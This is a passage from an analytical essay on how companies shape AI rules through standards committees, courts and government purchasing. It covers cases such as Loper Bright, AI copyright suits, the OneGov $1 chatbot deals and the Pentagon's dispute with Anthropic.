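SC 42 dates from 2017. An American body runs its secretariat, and its first chair, Wael William Diab, came from Huawei. By 2024 around 40 countries had voting membership. The committee therefore includes plenty of rivals, but they have less to fight about than the companies in 3GPP. A mobile standard can determine whose patents every phone maker must license. A standard on managing AI risk mostly determines how much work all developers have to do, and Microsoft, IBM and Huawei may well want the same thing there. In the European dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the resistance came largely from individual experts.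 IBM had an obvious commercial reason to spend money opposing Microsoft's document format, but nobody has a comparable reason to spend money on a stricter definition of risk.

SC 42 is also less open than the IETF. The IETF keeps its drafts and mailing lists in public archives, which let Simcoe trace thousands of proposals from first draft to publication. SC 42 circulates its drafts among members, and ISO sells the finished standards. ISO lists the committee's member countries but not its experts' employers. The best available data on affiliations are Corporate Europe Observatory's partial list of editors and the membership lists of a few national committees. Industry is heavily represented in both.

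The freedom to ignore a bad standard protects the internet better than it would protect people affected by AI, because the engineers who would have to build a bad protocol suffer from its faults and can refuse to build it. Even on the internet, this check depends on market power. *Who shapes Web standards* (2025) found that 20 of 397 organisations supplied half the representatives in the chartered groups of the World Wide Web Consortium, and that the four largest delegations from member organisations belonged to browser makers. If browser makers decline to build a web standard, it fails, whatever the committee decides. Refusal had less force against Office Open XML. Mark Shuttleworth, founder of the software company Canonical, refused to invest in it, but most offices already used Microsoft's programs.

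The people harmed by a weak AI risk standard are often not the ones who use it. A recruitment company has no reason to reject a lenient standard, and the job applicants it turns away have never heard of the standard. If the standard carries a legal benefit, such as Europe's presumption of conformity, companies have a reason to follow it even if it achieves nothing. SC 42's work can gain that benefit indirectly, through European standards based on it. ECOS reports that about 40% of the European standards cited in EU law are identical or nearly identical to ISO or IEC ones.

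### The American agency

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) works differently because its own staff write the text. Its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide released in January 2023, took 18 months of workshops and published drafts, and NIST counted more than 240 contributing organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government. A company can comment as often as it likes, but it can't edit the text or vote on it.

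Outsiders can see NIST's drafts and many of the comments, so outside scrutiny is a stronger check there than at SC 42. The other two checks, rivalry and users' freedom to walk away, are no stronger. Although the framework is voluntary, it has legal weight in Texas, where a law that took effect in January 2026 gives companies a defence if they substantially comply with NIST's guidance on generative AI.

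Since NIST is a government agency, anyone who persuades the White House can change its work without attending its workshops. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. This reflected a political preference, and no AI company is known to have requested it, but a company could use the same route.

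A NIST project could make seats on private standards committees less valuable. In 2025 NIST began a pilot of "zero drafts", in which its staff collect public input, write a preliminary standard and offer it to private committees as a starting point. A company gains an advantage when it submits its internal policy to a committee that has no draft yet. A public draft would remove much of that advantage, provided that the comments behind it came from more than the same few companies.

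Suppose the €1 million team from the JTC 21 estimate adds 5 to 25 percentage points to a company's chance of getting one clause it wants. If the clause has a 60% to 90% chance of lasting five years, each lasting clause costs about €4 million to €33 million. These inputs are guesses. The cost should be near the bottom of the range where companies agree and only a few overworked volunteers object. It should be near the top or above it where a rival spends as much to stop the clause, as IBM did with the document format.

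## Courts

A company can join a standards committee by paying for an engineer's time, but it usually gets a judge's decision only by suing or being sued. Courts are also much better at blocking rules than at writing them. A judge who finds that a state AI law violates the US Constitution can stop the state from enforcing it, which is enough for a company that wants no rule. But the judge can't write a milder law for a company that would have accepted one.

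Courts write rules where a statute is vague. US copyright law permits "fair use" without defining it precisely, so judges are working out whether a developer may train a model on books without permission. Families who have sued chatbot makers over suicides are asking courts to decide how careful those companies must be. But a judge answers only the questions the parties raise, on the evidence they supply. A safety group that wants mandatory testing of new models therefore has little to gain in court, while a company that wants to escape such testing may gain a great deal.

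### What limits money in court

In a US federal court, a plaintiff has to show a real injury that the court can remedy, so a company can't sue over a bill it merely dislikes. Neither side may discuss a pending case privately with the judge, so each sees the other's arguments and can answer them. The judge gives reasons, normally in public, and the loser can appeal to judges who had no part in the decision. None of these constraints applies when a company meets agency staff who are drafting a rule.

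Federal judges also serve for life, so they don't need campaign money, but many state judges need it to run for election. Elon Musk and groups he backed spent more than $20 million on a 2025 election for the Wisconsin Supreme Court, though their candidate lost by about ten points.

### Repeat players

Money can still help a party win without corrupting anybody. The legal scholar Marc Galanter explained how in "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead" (1974). *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*, by Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer, calls it perhaps the most influential article in their field. Galanter's follow-up, *Afterword*, describes "one-shotters", who use the courts only occasionally, and "repeat players", who fight many similar cases over time. Repeat players know the specialist lawyers, can prepare their paperwork with a lawsuit in mind, and can accept losing one case if it helps them in the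 next.

AI developers can also choose which cases produce a ruling. Suppose 20 customers sue a developer over the same clause in its terms of service. The developer can pay generously to settle the two cases with the worst facts and fight the one it is most likely to win. If it wins on appeal, the precedent weakens the other 17. Customers offered a settlement have no reason to refuse it for the sake of later customers.

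A well-funded plaintiff can also choose where and when to sue. The US Chamber of Commerce challenged the SEC's rule on share buybacks in the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court with a reputation for scepticism towards regulators, and won.

Studies of US trial courts broadly support Galanter. According to *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts* (2024), governments have generally done better than businesses, and businesses better than individuals. These win rates can't isolate the effect of money, because parties that settle their weak cases will win a larger share of the rest. *A Classic at 25* argues instead that success in court has little to do with why the "haves" do so well in life. This is plausible for AI companies, since a firm that gets the statute it wants may never need to sue.

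### Friends of the court

Outsiders file amicus briefs in almost every US Supreme Court case. Larsen and Devins (2016), in *The Amicus Machine*, interviewed 26 specialists to find out where the briefs come from. Lawyers for one side often recruit the groups they want the justices to hear from, match them with experienced Supreme Court lawyers and coordinate what each will argue. Insiders call the recruiter an "amicus wrangler". The Court requires a brief to disclose whether a party's lawyer wrote any of it or a party paid for it, but lawyers may still recruit supporters. Groups that appear independent may therefore share one organiser, as may the nonprofits that comment on agency rules after receiving company grants.

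Larsen and Devins cite a Reuters investigation which found that 66 of the roughly 17,000 lawyers with business before the Supreme Court took part in 43% of the cases it agreed to hear. They admit that the system is clubby and that people who can pay for the best advocates may get more of the justices' attention. But they defend it, partly because lawyers who appear repeatedly have a reputation to lose if they mislead the Court.

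Kearney and Merrill (2000), in *The Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on the Supreme Court*, tried to measure whether these briefs affect outcomes, using all 6,141 cases that the Court heard and disposed of between 1946 and 1995. When nobody filed an amicus brief, the petitioner, who asks the Court to overturn a ruling, won 60% of the time. Briefs for petitioners were associated with almost no change in that rate. Briefs for the other side, the respondent, were associated with a petitioner win rate of just under 53%, about seven points lower. Kearney and Merrill think respondents more often had inexperienced lawyers and so had more to gain from outside help.

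Having one or two briefs when the opponent had none may have helped, but having many more did not. This resembles the evidence on mass comments, where extra volume also seems to achieve little. There are exceptions, such as a 1996 case about whether psychotherapists could keep patients' disclosures out of court. Fourteen groups filed briefs for the privilege and none filed against it. The Court recognised the privilege, and Justice Scalia complained in dissent that no self-interested organisation exists to pursue the truth in federal courts, which is Olson's argument applied to judges.

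Later studies give companies less reason to spend heavily. Mann and Fronk's *Assessing the Influence of Amici on Supreme Court Decision Making* (2022) analysed 386 cases and 4,500 filings from the 2013 to 2018 terms and found that briefs from academics and think tanks had more noticeable effects than briefs from businesses and trade associations. *The Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on U.S. Supreme Court Opinion Content*, by Collins, Corley and Hamner, used plagiarism-detection software and found that the justices borrow language mainly from briefs that are well argued or repeat points made elsewhere, and that ideology also affects their borrowing.

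None of these studies can rule out that groups file in cases that were already going their way. Larsen and Devins wrote on SCOTUSblog that nobody can say for sure whether the briefs change outcomes. But even a small effect could make a brief worthwhile. A top Washington firm charged around $50,000 for one in the early 2000s. If a brief costs $100,000 today and adds one percentage point to the chance of winning, each additional win costs $10 million on average, before allowing for *d*. That would be a bargain for a national precedent on AI training data. An academic's brief might help a company more than the company's own, which gives companies a reason to recruit academics.

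### Teaching the judges

Businesses have also paid to shape how judges think. From 1976 to 1998, the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges ran a two-week economics course at a beachside hotel, with all expenses paid. Corporations and pro-business foundations supplied much of the money. Henry Manne, the institute's founder, recalled asking eleven major corporations for $10,000 each and getting it from all of them within weeks. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended.

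*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) compares judges' decisions before and after the course with those of colleagues who attended in other years. Judges from both parties applied, places went to whoever applied first, and the course was often full, so the year a judge attended depended partly on luck. After attending, appeals judges were about 16 to 17 percentage points more likely to vote against federal labour agencies and the Environmental Protection Agency. Trial judges sent convicted defendants to prison about six percentage points more often, though no corporate donor is known to have wanted that result.

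The evidence is good but not conclusive. In some versions of the analysis, judges' votes in cases involving the agencies were already shifting in the three years before they attended the course. The effect on those votes also disappears when courts and periods with more cases are given more weight. The method captures only the first few years after the course, so the effect may have faded later. Manne had raised money by stressing antitrust law, which restrains monopolies, but the researchers had only about a hundred antitrust cases and found no clear effect in them.

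To call this capture, one would have to show that the judges' votes served the public better before the course. Both liberal and conservative economists taught it, and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a liberal Supreme Court justice, praised it. Still, the donors reached judges with no opposing side there to respond, as there would be in a lawsuit. Companies that train models could pay for a similar course on AI, and many judges would probably welcome it. Since 2007, federal judges have had to report attendance at privately funded seminars, so the public could at least find out which judges attended.

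### The end of deference

For forty years, a federal judge who found a statute unclear generally had to accept the responsible agency's reading if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this practice, called Chevron deference after a 1984 case, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still learn from an agency's expertise and still respect its discretion where Congress clearly granted it.

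The case shows how outside money can bring a dispute to court. Herring fishers objected to paying up to about $710 a day for government-required observers on their boats. That sum alone would hardly justify years of litigation. The fishers' lawyers worked for free and had ties to the industrialist Charles Koch's political network, which opposes much federal regulation. The network needed an injured plaintiff, and the fishers filled that role.

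The law professors Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker examined appeals court rulings from 2003 to 2013. Agencies won about 77% of disputes in which judges applied Chevron deference and about 39% of those in which judges interpreted the statute without deferring. If the same gap applied to a company's challenge to an AI rule, the company's chance of winning would rise from 23% with deference to 61% without it. At $3 million per lawsuit, the average cost per win would fall from about $13 million to about $5 million. The actual drop is probably smaller, because judges tended to defer on rules that agencies had prepared with care.

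A win should also last longer, which raises *d*. Before 2024, an agency that lost could sometimes adopt a new reading of the same unclear statute. Now the court's reading stands unless Congress or a later court changes it. But a lenient reading that a company obtains from an agency is now less secure, because an opponent with standing to sue can ask a judge to reject it.

AI rules are especially vulnerable to legal challenges because agencies often have to base them on old statutes. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed using the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report on their most powerful models. The Biden administration left office before finishing the rule. If a later administration tried again, a developer could argue that the 1950 act does not authorize the rule, and the judge would not have to defer to the department's reading.

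Three days after *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court also gave companies more time to challenge federal rules. Two trade associations had sued over the Federal Reserve's 2011 cap on debit card fees after the six-year deadline. They then added a plaintiff, Corner Post, a North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018, and the Court held that its six years began when the rule first harmed it. An industry that misses the deadline to challenge an AI rule may therefore be able to find a newer company that can still sue.

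### Suits against state laws

*Loper Bright* does little to help companies that challenge state AI and online-safety laws, since those suits rest mostly on the constitutional right to free speech. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, has brought many of them. Most are about children's use of social media, but the arguments would also apply to laws on chatbots.

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued directly over Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into realistic nude images. The ban carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI waited nearly three months after the law was signed and asked for an emergency order three days before it took effect on 1 August 2026. The judge refused, largely because of this delay, and in September also refused a longer block, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't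 Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that the judge found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state. xAI appealed the same day.

xAI had a different result in Colorado, where in April 2026 it challenged a state law against discrimination by AI systems. On 14 May Colorado replaced that law with one that takes effect in January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reported in October that enforcement was still suspended. The timing suggests that the suit contributed to the repeal, but legislators had already delayed the old law once, and the state was also under pressure from the Trump administration, whose Justice Department had a task force for challenging state AI laws.

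The table gives the latest stage of nine suits that moved in 2026.

| State law | Latest stage | Result for industry |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio: parental consent for social media | Appeals court restored it, June | Loss |
| Texas: age checks in app stores | Supreme Court allowed enforcement, July | Loss |
| Minnesota: ban on nudification tools | Judge refused to block it, September | Loss, on appeal |
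| Florida: limits on children's accounts | Appeals court allowed enforcement, October | Loss |
| Georgia: age checks for social media | Appeals court allowed enforcement, October | Loss |
| Tennessee: parental consent for accounts | Appeals court revived the bid to block it, August | Partial win |
| Colorado: AI discrimination | Legislature replaced it, May | Law gone, no ruling |
| Florida: moderation of political content | Judge ordered a trial, June | Undecided |
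| New York: warning labels on websites | NetChoice sued, November | Undecided |

That makes five losses, one partial win, one repeal without a ruling and two open cases. The list is incomplete, and a list of 2025 rulings would look better for industry because NetChoice won permanent blocks on similar laws in Arkansas and Louisiana that year. Most of the five losses are also provisional. In Georgia, for example, the appeals court found only that NetChoice had not shown it was likely to win, as Law360's *11th Circ. Says Ga. Can Enforce Social Media Age Check Law* reports. NetChoice was also preparing to take the Ohio case to the Supreme Court, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026).

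The losses can fit Galanter's theory, because a state is a repeat player too. Its attorney general has permanent staff, and a ruling for Ohio helps Georgia. Companies have also made poor choices about which cases to fight. Most of the internet industry stayed out of a 2025 Supreme Court case on age checks for pornography sites, apparently to avoid defending pornography, and the Court upheld the checks. Mike Masnick, a critic of such laws who writes for the blog Techdirt, argues that staying out later hurt the companies. Techdirt also attributes the Ohio ruling to a "moral panic" about social media. If that is right, public attention can reduce business's power even over unelected judges.

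Companies can benefit from challenging a law even if they eventually lose. A judge first blocked Ohio's law in January 2024, so companies avoided complying with it for about 29 months. Florida's law on political content has been in litigation since 2021. According to Masnick and Gellis's blog, the judge who first blocked it still thinks it is impossible to obey but has ordered a trial. If *d* counts only outcomes that last five years, it gives the Ohio delay no value, although a social media company would surely have paid for it.

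Suppose a challenge to a state law costs $2 million through the first appeal and has a 10% to 40% chance of blocking the law. If a win has a 60% to 90% chance of lasting five years, each block that lasts that long costs about $6 million to $33 million on average. These inputs are guesses, but the 2026 results point towards the upper end of the cost range for laws that protect children. Each block also applies in only one state, or a few if an appeals court's reasoning covers neighbouring states, so a company that wants to avoid similar laws everywhere has to pay for several challenges.

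### Copyright and AI training

Copyright suits against AI companies pit one concentrated interest against another. Publishers, record labels and news organisations have lawyers, money and a great deal to lose. The New York Times spent $10.8 million in 2024 on litigation over generative AI, mainly its suit against OpenAI and Microsoft.

By the end of 2025, US trial judges had ruled on fair use in three disputes about AI training.

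| Case | Ruling | Who gained |
|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* | Copying legal summaries to build a rival search tool was not fair use | Copyright owner |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Training on books was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated copies was not | Both |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Training on books was fair use on the evidence in this case | AI company |

Courts in Europe were divided too. In November 2025 a London judge rejected most of the photo agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, and a Munich court ruled that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in German song lyrics.

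The richer side has not always won AI copyright cases. Thomson Reuters won against Ross, and Meta won against 13 authors, both with far more money than their opponents. But Anthropic, then worth $183 billion, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case that three authors had started. The facts and the statute mattered more in that case than Anthropic's legal budget. Anthropic had downloaded millions of pirated books, and the law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work wilfully copied.

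Those authors could fight because US courts can combine many similar claims into a class action and lawyers can work for a share of the award. Neither would have been enough without large fixed damages, because a single author could hardly prove how much income they had lost from one copied book. Together, these three features of the law overcame the disadvantage of large groups that Olson described. The settlement covered nearly 500,000 books at about $3,000 each. Authors who had not registered their copyright in time generally got nothing.

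Money still affected all three cases. Ross closed in early 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit, four years before the judge ruled. Anthropic settled before a trial on the piracy claims, which also spared it an appeal that might have overturned the favourable part of the ruling. Galanter expected repeat players to behave this way. In Meta's case, the judge wrote that the plaintiffs "made the wrong arguments", even though a leading litigation firm represented them, and suggested that a better-prepared challenge might succeed.

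Settlements between large companies can also exclude everyone else. In late 2025 Universal and Warner, two of the biggest record labels, dropped claims against AI music companies in return for licensing deals. If the industry comes to treat such licences as the normal price of training data, start-ups may be unable to afford them. Established developers would then have the protection from new rivals that Stigler expected industries to seek from governments.

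The copyright rulings are therefore evidence that money does not decide cases when both sides can afford to litigate fully. They are weak evidence about disputes between a large company and a person with few resources. Derek Mobley, who says that Workday's screening tools helped to reject him from more than 100 jobs, sued the software company in 2023. In May 2025 a judge allowed him to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over, which gives his lawyers a claim large enough to be worth pursuing. An applicant whose complaint can't be combined with thousands of others may never find a lawyer, so the case may never reach a judge.

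## Government purchasing

A government department can set rules for an AI system by writing them into the purchase contract. The contract can settle what staff may use a model for, who tests it, who sees the data typed into it and whether the supplier may train on that data. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts contracts from notice and comment. Another law requires comment on general purchasing regulations, but not on the terms that an agency and a supplier negotiate. The public often sees those terms only after both sides have signed, if at all.

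In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and "ideologically neutral". A law imposing neutrality on every chatbot would probably have violated the constitutional right to free speech, but a condition of purchase didn't need a vote in Congress. The order binds only companies that want to sell to the government. Such conditions don't always spread to the products everyone else uses. Anthropic, for example, makes a separate version of its Claude model, Claude Gov, for national security agencies.

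### From need to renewal

Consider a benefits office that wants software to answer claimants' questions. Its officials make five decisions, and a supplier can affect each of them.

| Step | What officials decide | How a supplier can shape it |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Whether the office needs a chatbot | Demonstrations, free trials, estimates of the staff time it would save |
| Specification | What the chatbot must do and connect to | Suggesting features that only its own product has |
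| Competition | Whether to invite every company, a shortlist or just one | Getting onto pre-approved lists, or arguing that no rival can do the job |
| Award | Which bid is best on price and quality | A low opening price or, illegally, favours to an official |
| Renewal | Whether to extend the contract or start again | Staff habits and stored data, which make leaving expensive |

Early decisions matter most because they narrow later ones. If an office requires a chatbot that runs inside the email program its staff already use, the maker of that program has an advantage, even though the requirement may be sensible. US rules generally bar a company from supplying a product if an agency paid it to write the complete specification. Companies can still tell officials what is on the market, and officials who have never bought a language model need that information from someone. A large supplier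 negotiates similar terms with dozens of agencies, which makes it a repeat player in Galanter's sense, while the official it negotiates with may be doing so for the first time.

Losing bidders provide a check that comment dockets lack. In the United States, they can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which normally rules within 100 days, and a company that has lost a big contract has good reason to pay for lawyers. But competitors may never hear about a free trial, and by the time the agency holds a competition, its staff may have spent a year learning one product.

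### Boeing's tankers

After the attacks of September 2001, Congress let the US Air Force lease 100 refuelling tankers from Boeing instead of buying them, in a deal worth more than $20 billion. The Congressional Budget Office calculated in 2003 that the lease would cost $1.3 billion to $2 billion more than a purchase.

Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force acquisition official, negotiated the tanker lease with Boeing while discussing a job with its finance chief, Michael Sears. She joined the company in January 2003 at a salary of $250,000. In 2004 she pleaded guilty to conspiracy, and she served nine months in prison. She admitted agreeing to a higher price than she thought appropriate, as "a parting gift to Boeing", and favouring the company on other contracts after it hired her daughter and her daughter's future husband. Sears was sentenced to four months. Congress cancelled the lease, and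 Boeing paid $615 million in 2006 to settle this case and another about a competitor's documents.

This is the clearest recorded evidence of influence in any of these venues, because the official herself explained how the favours had affected her decisions. The tanker deal didn't survive review, so *d* in the cost formula was zero, and the settlement greatly raised *c*. The influence therefore cost the company far more than it first appeared to, which was one executive's salary for a say in a contract worth billions. Corrupt deals that nobody discovers would look much better for the company, but no study can include them.

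Boeing never collected the generous price it had obtained through a crime. The Air Force later held a real competition, which Northrop Grumman and the parent company of Airbus won in 2008. Boeing protested successfully to the GAO and won a new contest in 2011 with a largely fixed price for 179 aircraft. Competition from a rival had forced that price so low that Boeing has since lost more than $7 billion on the programme.

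### Palantir and the English health service

In March 2020 NHS England, which runs England's health service, urgently needed to combine data on beds, ventilators and staff. Palantir, an American data company, agreed to help for £1 and paid for the engineers itself. In December 2020 NHS England signed a two-year contract with Palantir for £23.5 million without an open tender. The news site openDemocracy went to court, and in 2021 the government agreed to consult the public before extending Palantir's work beyond the pandemic.

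Two more contracts in 2023, for £11.5 million and £24.9 million, kept the system running while NHS England held a competition for a permanent national data platform. A consortium led by Palantir won the contract that November, worth up to £330 million over seven years.

There was no known crime here. Lock-in, a buyer's dependence on a supplier because switching has become costly, is lawful, and so is offering to work for £1 in an emergency. People disagree about how much lock-in mattered. NHS England points out that the final contract followed an open competition that other companies could have won. Critics reply that by then Palantir had spent more than three years learning how the health service's data worked, at public expense, and that switching to a rival would have meant rebuilding tools staff already used.

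Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Palantir's British head had sent an email titled "Buying our way in", proposing to acquire small companies that already served the NHS. Palantir called the language regrettable. It also hired a former director of AI from the health service's digital unit. Neither fact shows that the judges of the 2023 competition favoured Palantir. The bidders' scores would be better evidence, particularly on any criterion that rewarded experience with NHS data. If Palantir won by a wide margin on the other criteria, the £1 contract probably didn't decide the result.

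### Microsoft's free upgrades

In August 2021, after Russian hackers broke into federal agencies, President Biden asked technology executives for help, and Microsoft promised $150 million in technical services. Renee Dudley reported for ProPublica in 2024 that Microsoft also upgraded agencies' existing licences to a more expensive bundle with advanced security features, free for a limited period, and sent consultants to install it.

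When the free period ended, an agency could either start paying for Microsoft's bundle or remove the software that now protected its network. Former Microsoft employees told ProPublica that the company had expected agencies to stay, and that the upgrades also displaced competitors' products. Microsoft treated the offer as a 100% discount on existing contracts, so no new competition took place.

The lock-in is well documented, but its legality is disputed. Several legal experts told ProPublica that the arrangement might have broken purchasing or antitrust law. Microsoft replied that its only aim had been to answer an urgent government request, and nobody has faced criminal charges over it. The agencies also badly needed the protection. A few months after a major hack, a purchasing officer would have struggled to justify refusing it for free on the ground that leaving might be expensive in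 2024.

### Competition, connections and discretion

The European Court of Auditors found in 2023 that the share of EU public tenders with a single bid had risen from 23.5% in 2011 to 41.8% in 2021. A single bid can mean that officials wrote the specification around one company, but it can also mean that only one company makes the product or that other companies found bidding too much trouble.

Karam Kang and Robert Miller's *Winning by Default* (2022) examines why US federal agencies so often get only one bid for information technology and telecoms, the category closest to AI. It estimates a model in which officials decide how hard to look for sellers and then bargain with those they find. An extra bidder saved the government less than one would expect, because sellers of a given product were fairly similar and officials could negotiate a lone seller's price down. So an agency that limits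 competition may save itself effort without paying much more. But the model takes the agency's requirements as given, so it can't show whether a supplier shaped them. It also leaves out the cost of being locked in to the winner years later.

Giving officials more freedom can save money too. Oriana Bandiera and three colleagues ran an experiment with 600 purchasing officers in Punjab, Pakistan, and reported in 2021 that officers with more autonomy paid 9% less for goods of the same quality. The savings came mainly where the supervisors who normally approved purchases had been slow. Decio Coviello and colleagues found that when Italian officials had more discretion over public works, the same firms won contracts more often, with no sign of worse results. But in Hungary, Ferenc Szucs found that officials with more discretion paid higher prices to less productive firms. Discretion seems to help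 when the main problem is slow approval and to hurt when it is favouritism. Most of this evidence concerns stationery and building work, whose quality officials can judge much more easily than a language model's.

Political connections appear to bring in contracts. *Politically Connected Boards of Directors and the Allocation of Procurement Contracts* (Eitan Goldman, Jörg Rocholl and Jongil So, 2013) classified the directors of S&P 500 companies by party. After Republicans took both houses of Congress in 1994, companies with Republican-linked boards received significantly more federal contract money, and those with Democratic-linked boards received less. The gap was large and remained after adjusting for industry, and a similar one appeared after the 2000 presidential election. Because the election changed the value of connections that companies already had, successful contractors hiring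 politicians doesn't fully explain the result.

In a Czech study by Vitezslav Titl and Benny Geys, companies that had donated 10% more to a party received 0.5–0.6% more in public contracts when that party gained power. For a company with €10 million in contracts and €10,000 in donations, an extra €1,000 donated would correspond to roughly €50,000 to €60,000 in extra sales. Only a fraction of that would be profit. Donors may also differ from other companies in ways the researchers couldn't observe.

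David Schoenherr's evidence from South Korea suggests that governments get worse value when they award contracts through political connections. After a new president put members of his own networks in charge of state-owned firms, those firms gave more contracts to private companies run by people from the same networks. These companies then did worse work and raised their costs more often. In the United States, Jonathan Brogaard, Matthew Denes and Ran Duchin found that connected companies tended to bid low and then renegotiate the amount, so comparing only winning bids would make these companies look cheaper than they were.

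Officials who move to suppliers are harder to study. The GAO reported in 2021 that 14 large defence contractors employed more than 1,700 former Pentagon officials who had recently held senior or purchasing jobs. The count alone doesn't show influence, because companies also have good reason to hire people who understand military needs. Simon Luechinger and Christoph Moser found that defence companies' share prices rose when they hired former officials, so investors expected some benefit, from either expertise or access. An official who hopes for a job might go easy on a company, as Druyun did, or might drive a hard bargain to impress it. Researchers don't yet know how often each happens.

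### Chatbots for a dollar

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for the rest of the US government, began offering chatbots at almost no cost through its OneGov programme. GSA (2025) announced ChatGPT Enterprise at $1 per agency. A few days later Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government, also for $1, and Google followed with Gemini at $0.47 per agency. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, giving about 3.4 million people access to the tools, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026).

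Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, warned that the real costs would come later. Federal purchasing rules already caution officials about suppliers who price below cost to win a contract. She doubted that agencies would become technically tied to one product, but thought habit would have the same effect. She said that if she had to delete her own Claude account, with all her projects in it, "I would weep." She expected the government to have lost its bargaining power by the time it had to renew, and urged agencies to secure good terms while they could still walk away.

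The three deals came up for renewal on 30 September 2026.

| Supplier | Original price | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | A 27-month deal from October 2026, with no licence fee and 50% off usage |
| Anthropic | $1 | A one-month extension, then 40% off usage with no minimum purchase |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | Two extensions at the old terms, the second to 28 February 2027 |

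OpenAI's licence normally costs $15 per user per month, according to the company's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reports that Google's second extension came two days after the first ran out.

These terms are better than Tillipman's warning suggests. Three suppliers with similar products were competing for the same customer, and none tried to charge full price. But agencies now pay for what they use, so their bills grow with their dependence. If an agency's usage triples, it will pay one and a half times what its original usage would have cost at full price, even with a 50% discount. The analyst firm Gartner has said that customers struggle to predict such bills because suppliers don't explain clearly how they count usage (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

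GSA credits the AI agreements with about $1.4 billion in savings, or about $400 per employee with access. If GSA measured savings against list prices, as is usual for discounts, the figure includes many subscriptions that agencies would never have bought at those prices. It is also a poor measure of the companies' costs, since they had to supply computing power but gave up few sales.

A better test of lock-in will be whether any agency changes its main supplier over the next few years. Lock-in would affect policy as well as prices if officials who rely on a company's chatbot became reluctant to regulate the company. Nobody seems to have studied this, and it would be worth doing soon, while some agencies still haven't signed up.

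### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In mid-2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed larger agreements, worth up to $200 million each, with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that kill without human control. Anthropic relied on the department's promise to follow the policy. It had no technical means of enforcing it and couldn't see directly how the military used the model.

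In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic then dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

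At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide its services without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. The department then formally applied the label, which it had normally reserved for companies linked to adversaries such as China, and cancelled Anthropic's contracts.

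The department had relied on two different statutes, which is why the dispute went to two courts.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The government's only justification for its three actions was a four-page memo, written after two of them. Government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin concluded that officials had unlawfully punished the company for criticising them and had denied it a fair chance to respond first. She also accepted that the department could buy from whomever it liked.

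A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other statute, upholding the label by two votes to one on 25 September, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). In April the court had refused to suspend the label while it considered the case, because it did not want to manage the military's AI supply during a war. The majority thought the department had enough evidence that the restrictions on Claude and the unsettled contract could make Claude unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk.

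Lin's ruling remained in effect after the appeals court's decision. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

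### Did the buyer control the supplier?

The department controlled the terms of its purchases. One memorandum from Hegseth put the same clause into every new AI contract, and OpenAI and xAI accepted the department's terms, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. Because other suppliers were available, the department could do without one. If Anthropic's negotiation was an attempt by industry to influence military policy, it was one of the most expensive failures in AI policy so far. The company negotiated for months without getting the two limits into the department's contracts, gave up an agreement worth up to $200 million, and said that it risked losing contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions more.

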